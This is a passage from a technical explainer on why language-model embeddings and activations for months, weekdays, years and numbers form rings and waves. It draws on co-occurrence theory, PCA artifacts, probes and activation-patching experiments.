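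If all N words follow the worked kernel, in which co-occurrence halves with each month of separation, the basic pair has an eigenvalue of about 0.15N and the gap to the second pair is about 0.08N. Deleting the months' block introduces an error with a norm of 3, the eigenvalue of the block's constant mode. The bound on sin Θ is therefore about 75/N, which allows a tilt of almost 50 degrees with 100 seasonal words and about 4 degrees with 1,000.

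The eigenvector equation, used earlier for the war years, shows that the deletion barely moves the months. This needs a separate check because even a small tilt of the whole pattern might be concentrated on them. Each month's coordinate is a sum of terms, and the deletion removes only the twelve that come from months. These account for about 1.95 out of 0.15N, or roughly 13/N of the total, where N is the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 seasonal words, every month moves towards the centre by the same proportion, a little over 1%, so the ring keeps its shape.

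The argument works for a fixed number of waves and a growing vocabulary. Finer waves have smaller eigenvalues and smaller gaps, so the argument needs a larger vocabulary to cover them. It also doesn't apply directly to the test with ten helper words, which deleted 144 of the 484 entries. That test succeeds because, as in the four-word table, each month's associations with the helper words are enough to locate it.

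Korchinski and colleagues had already used this reasoning to explain a similar finding about analogies. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues showed that "king − man + woman" still leads to "queen" after removing every sentence that contains both words of a pair such as king and queen. In the attribute model, this deletion changes about 2^d of the table's 2^d × 2^d entries, and the norm of the change is at most about √(2^d), which is small next to eigenvalues of order 2^d. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for matching pairs to zero in Wikipedia data, analogy accuracy hardly fell until the embeddings had so many dimensions that they included noisy patterns.

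### Words that differ in more than their season

Real words also differ in gender, number, subject and much else, and these differences might obscure the ring. To address this, Karkada and colleagues combine the seasonal model with the attribute model. Each word has one of N seasons and a value of +1 or −1 for each of d attributes. The vocabulary contains one word for each of the N × 2^d combinations.

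Season and attributes influence co-occurrence independently, so their effects multiply. Attribute r multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s_r a_r b_r, where a_r and b_r are the words' values for that attribute and s_r is its strength. If the strength is 0.5, two words that agree on the attribute co-occur 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree co-occur half as often.

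The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI = K(t_x − t_y) + A + Σ_r β_r a_r b_r, with β_r = ½ log( (1 + s_r) / (1 − s_r) )

where t_x and t_y are the two words' seasons and A is a constant. For a strength of 0.5, β_r is about 0.55. Because the season and the attributes appear in separate terms, each eigenvector depends on only one of them:

| Pattern over the vocabulary | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
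| Seasonal wave k, the same for all attributes | 2^d × μ_k |
| Attribute r, the same for all seasons | N × 2^d × β_r |
| Any pattern that combines a season with an attribute, or several attributes | 0 |

The constant pattern has its own eigenvalue, and centering removes it. The seasonal waves are exactly those of the simpler model, with larger eigenvalues, so the ring is still there. Attributes can only push the ring down the list of components. In the whole vocabulary, a strong attribute may rank above the first seasonal wave. Among the months this doesn't matter, because all twelve have the same attributes, so an attribute pattern gives them all the same value and centering the months removes it.

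The separation is exact for PMI. M* flattens large values, so in M* some patterns that combine season and attributes would have small but nonzero eigenvalues.

The model's vocabulary is unrealistic because most combinations of season and attributes have no word in a real language. Simulations of the attribute model suggest that these gaps are harmless. With twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which leaves less than 3% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise. Analogy performance was still excellent once the embeddings had at least twelve dimensions. They didn't test a vocabulary with seasons in this way, and real languages don't omit words at random.

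### How well the assumptions fit real words

The derivation spreads the words' seasons evenly over the year, but real words probably cluster around holidays, harvests and the height of summer and winter. Uneven spacing changes the eigenvectors but leaves the words on the same closed curve, provided the embedding keeps enough waves to describe it. Choosing helpers from only two opposite seasons is a more serious problem, because words like "ski" and "beach" separate January from July but can't distinguish April from October. To recover a ring, the helpers must cover at least two directions that don't lie on the same line through the centre. The directions of the arrows for the 100 most seasonal words would show how evenly those words cover the year.

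Words clearly do not all share a single profile g, and the derivation does not need them to. "Christmas" has a sharp peak, "rain" has a broad one, and "equinox" has two. If each word i has its own profile g_i, the excess co-occurrence of words i and j is the average of g_i(t) × g_j(t) over the year. The months' block is then exactly circulant as long as the months' profiles are shifted copies of one another, whatever profiles the other words have.

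Unequal profiles matter more for how well the ring is protected. If a word's seasonal swing is a fifth as strong as a month's, it contributes (1/5)², or 1/25, as much as a month does to the eigenvalue of the seasonal wave. A vocabulary of 25,000 such words would therefore protect the ring about as well as 1,000 words with the full swing. So N in the argument is an effective number of words, which may be far smaller than the vocabulary, and nobody seems to have measured it.

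Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Even when the season is known, months co-occur because writers list them in order, give ranges such as "from March to May", and put two dates in one sentence. These co-occurrences also depend on calendar distance, so they can produce the same circulant table without any seasonal words.

The deletion experiment helps separate the two explanations. The reconstructed values can only come from words other than months. If direct links between month names contributed much, the reconstruction would fall short of the original values, most of all for neighbouring months. Karkada and colleagues report a close match, which favours the shared-season explanation. But they judge the match by eye and from centered inner products, and centering removes any tendency that all months share, such as appearing together in articles full of dates. Subtracting the reconstructed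 block from the original at each distance between months would estimate how much the direct links add.

The shape of the kernel is another reason for caution, because a smooth seasonal profile g would not produce it. The autocorrelation of a smooth g has a rounded top, and its eigenvalues fall off quickly with k. The exponential kernel that fits the Wikipedia counts has a sharp point at distance zero, and its eigenvalues fall only as 1/k². To produce this kernel, g would need a very narrow peak, or something besides g would have to make the names of nearby months co-occur more often. Twelve months are too few to distinguish these explanations, but the 365 calendar dates are spaced finely enough that they could.

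## What a sinusoidal pattern does and does not show

Distance-dependent co-occurrence alone can produce sine waves in a model's embeddings. The waves therefore don't show that the data contain a cycle, that the model has learned arithmetic with remainders, that it calculates by moving around the circle, or that the points between two words have a meaning, though readers tend to draw one of these conclusions.

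### Smooth data also produce waves

The years from 1700 to 2020 produced waves and a horseshoe although they don't form a cycle, and so do many other kinds of data. Shinn (2023) calls this effect phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that principal component analysis of signals that vary smoothly in time or space returns oscillating components even if the signals don't oscillate. They warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

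Small shifts in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from brain recordings. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped burst z(t), which rises and falls once, but neuron i responds early by a small time τ_i. Its response is then

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where a_i is the strength of the response. Without the shifts there would be a single component, the burst itself. The shifts add a second one with the shape of the burst's slope, which goes up and then down. Larger shifts bring in the second derivative, which changes direction once more. Side by side, these components look like successive waves, although each neuron fired only one burst.

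The same mathematics appears in physics. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows that when translation symmetry holds on a regular lattice, the principal components are related to the lattice's Fourier modes.

In theory, eigenvalues clearly distinguish a ring from a smooth open line. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) notes that each phantom oscillation has its own frequency and that lower frequencies explain more variance. On a ring, by contrast, each frequency appears twice, with equal eigenvalues. This difference can be hard to see with only twelve words from a real text. The table below compares a ring of twelve concepts, an open line of twelve concepts and the months in text8. In the first two, co-occurrence halves with every step, and the values come from the formulas for rings and open sequences.

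| | Ring | Open line | Months in text8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest eigenvalues | 1.95, 1.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 2.21, 1.71, 1.21, 0.93 | 2.17, 1.59, 0.88, 0.76 |
| Share of the k = 1 wave in components 1 and 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.86 |
| R² for distance around the ring | 1.00 | about 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Median step in the leading plane | 30° | 29° | 31° |

An open line would score about as well as the months on all of these measures. Its R² is high because the diagonal dominates the variance and only a few pairs are much closer around the ring than along the line. The single wide gap between the line's two ends has little effect on the median step.

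The gap between the first and last concepts distinguishes a ring from an open line. In the leading plane, they are 30 degrees apart on the ring and 88 degrees apart on the line. In the full space, the squared distance between them is 1.00 on the ring, the same as for any other neighbours, and 2.00 on the line. The most useful check is therefore to compare this pair with ordinary neighbours. The months pass a version of this check, since Prieto and colleagues found that January correlates more strongly with December than with August.

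A shuffle test can't distinguish concepts arranged in a circle from concepts arranged along an open line. It shows only that the order of the concepts matters, which is true in both cases.

Even a closed curve doesn't prove that the underlying quantity is cyclic. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, trained a small video model on a game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The car's position runs from a wall on one side to a goal on the other, yet the activations form a closed curve. Wurgaft and colleagues explain that the views at the wall and at the goal are both visually distinctive, and the model gives them similar activations. (In Llama 3.1 8B, the same researchers found loops for weekdays and months and open curves for letters and ages, so their method does not close every sequence.)

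### Spikes in number embeddings

Embeddings of whole numbers contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models whose embeddings contain such waves have learned remainders, and found that they often have not.

Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in Llama 3. In every pretrained model examined, the Fourier transform of these numbers' embeddings along the number line had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. A spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours. The models included GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3, several language models that aren't transformers, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The spikes even appear in the Fourier transform of a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

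Fu and colleagues then trained their own models, with about 300 million parameters each, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they fitted a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding and scored it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The transformer scored 96 for remainders after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

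A one-dimensional example, based on the construction in their proof, shows how this can happen. Write each number as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and give it the embedding r + Bm. The average embedding for each last digit increases by 1 with each step in r, whatever B is, so the power at period 10 and its harmonics doesn't depend on B. If B is 0.001, the numbers form ten separate clumps, one for each last digit. If B is 100, numbers with the same last digit are scattered along the line among all the others, so a linear probe can't pick them out.

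Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. A linear probe can beat chance at predicting a number's remainder after division by T only if the embeddings have Fourier power at period T or its harmonics, but no amount of power guarantees that the best probe will do much better than chance. The probe's accuracy depends on how much the embeddings differ between remainders relative to how much they differ among numbers with the same remainder, and the Fourier spectrum measures only the differences between remainders.

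To find out which features of text make remainders readable, Fu and colleagues altered the training data and retrained the transformer:

| Training text | κ for division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per sequence | 53.0 |
| Cut into windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| At most 1 number per sequence | 45.0 |
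| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random by overall frequency | chance |

All of these versions had nearly the same spikes. The readable remainders therefore come from several sources, including the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context. Word2vec, trained on the original text, scored only 29.3. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of these models on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one first trained on redrawn numbers.

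The last row of the table is hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. When every number is redrawn at random, all pairs of numbers are equally associated after adjusting for frequency. Their block of M* is then constant, and centering removes it. The theorem for M* would therefore predict no spikes, but the spikes remain. They must come from frequency, which M* divides out and a language model evidently retains. But each word has only one frequency, so frequency can supply only one direction in the embedding, while a circle needs two and ten separate digits need nine.

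Co-occurrence in unaltered text can provide these further directions. Suppose numbers with the same last digit co-occur a little more than others, as round numbers do in "20, 30 or 40". If the boost is the same for every digit, the kernel rises at distances 0, 10, 20 and so on, but still depends only on distance. As with the last-digit stripes in Gemma's years, this adds nine patterns, here with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. A linear probe can use them to separate the digits.

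In real text the boost is probably larger for round numbers, so that 20 and 30 are more strongly associated than 21 and 31. The spikes would remain, but the kernel would no longer depend only on distance. Fu and colleagues attribute the spikes to frequency and don't fit a kernel to number pairs, so it is unclear how close number co-occurrence is to translation symmetry.

Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Llama's tokenizer splits such numbers into groups of three digits, so each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Sums that fit into a single token don't require this reduction, and probes stayed near chance on models trained on them. In base 15, the remainders that probes could recover were those modulo 3, 5 and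 15.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A model could answer "What is four months after November?" by starting at November on the ring and turning 120 degrees. The ring alone is not evidence that the model calculates this way, because co-occurrence would arrange the months in a ring anyway. Researchers test this by changing the model's activations and seeing how its answers change.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circular representations of days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the first five principal components of the activation at the token for the starting day or month and fitted a linear probe that maps them to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the one for a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing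 the entire activation with one from a question that used the new day or month.

They also tried the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text, without any arithmetic questions. In layer 8 of Mistral, this plane worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. When they used both in layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still worked, but the fitted probe had almost no effect. In layer 5, they moved the point to many positions inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral uses the point's angle as the starting day.

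So the models read the starting day or month from the circle. This leaves open what they do with it next.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* follows the calculation further in Llama-3.1-8B. It finds that the model turns the month into a number, adds in base 10 and then converts the sum back into a month. For six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and maps 14 to February. There are several pieces of evidence:

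- The month and the number of months to add come together at the last token of the question, in layer 18. The answer can be read there immediately afterwards, but a ring of answers appears at that position only in layers 22 to 25.
- Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months makes the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.
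- Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, makes the model output the sum 14. This works in more than 60% of cases, if one also counts answers that are too high by exactly 100.
- Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of that layer's work on sums. Switching them off reduces accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer leaves it at 86%. Their activity repeats with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none of them has a period of 12.

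The model's mistakes fit this account. With January counted as 1, Llama-3.1-8B was right every time the sum was at most 12. When the answer wrapped into another year, accuracy fell to 55.0% (68.1% for sums that wrap once and 30.8% for those that wrap twice). If the model added on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Many of the wrong answers also came after a correct addition. When the researchers copied activations from the questions the model got wrong into addition problems, it gave the right sum 63% of the time.

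The error rates depend on how the model is tested, though. Engels and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, the earlier version, 144 month questions, 78 of which wrap around the year, and it got all but one right. They used a different prompt and counted the highest-scoring month as the answer. The copying experiments are therefore better evidence for base-10 addition than the mistakes are.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. If later layers convert August's position on the circle to 8, then moving the point to October changes the 8 to 10, and the answer changes accordingly. Engels and colleagues changed the input to the calculation, which would have the same effect whether the model rotates or adds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined the addition itself, but in only one model, and it doesn't explain how the model gets from 14 back to February. The weekday results also fit this account less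 neatly than the month results. With Monday as 1, the sums copied out of weekday questions are consistently 4 too high, and the researchers do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

### The space between the days

Plots of the weekdays often include a smooth curve through the seven points. If the curve is part of the model's representation, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something, perhaps midnight or uncertainty about which day it is.

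Results from Wurgaft and colleagues seem to support this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations of all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, probability passed gradually from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line across the ring instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

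Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in layer 2 of the same model, with sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps along the curve changed the output very little near each weekday and much more between weekdays. They found the same pattern with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. They attribute the difference between the layers to layer 28 being close to the output, so that a gradual change there passes almost directly into the probabilities. A change in layer 2 still has to go through most of the network, which can amplify or suppress it.

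The seven regions of low sensitivity around the weekdays also extend inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. For small movements along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally has activations in that region, though they say this link needs more study. Part of the pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names, since removing those names from the output weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it.

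A more direct approach is to look for text that puts activations between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed these shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

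They then tested whether the model uses the small shifts, with unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day in that direction rather than along the ring.

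Even when the day was uncertain, as in sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days rather than in the gap between them. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre.

In natural text, the words before a weekday can obscure the ring by shifting the whole ring, mostly without rotating it. When Gupta and colleagues plotted excerpts from web pages that end in a weekday, the points for each day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared.

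The co-occurrence theorem determines only the positions of the words, so it allows the gaps between them to be empty. A position between two words gets a meaning from the statistics only if some other word belongs there. Such words exist for the months. If co-occurrence follows the season, "midsummer" should point in a direction between June and July, and in the Wikipedia embeddings the 365 calendar dates form a nearly continuous curve. But English has hardly any words for a time between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to weekdays and suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.
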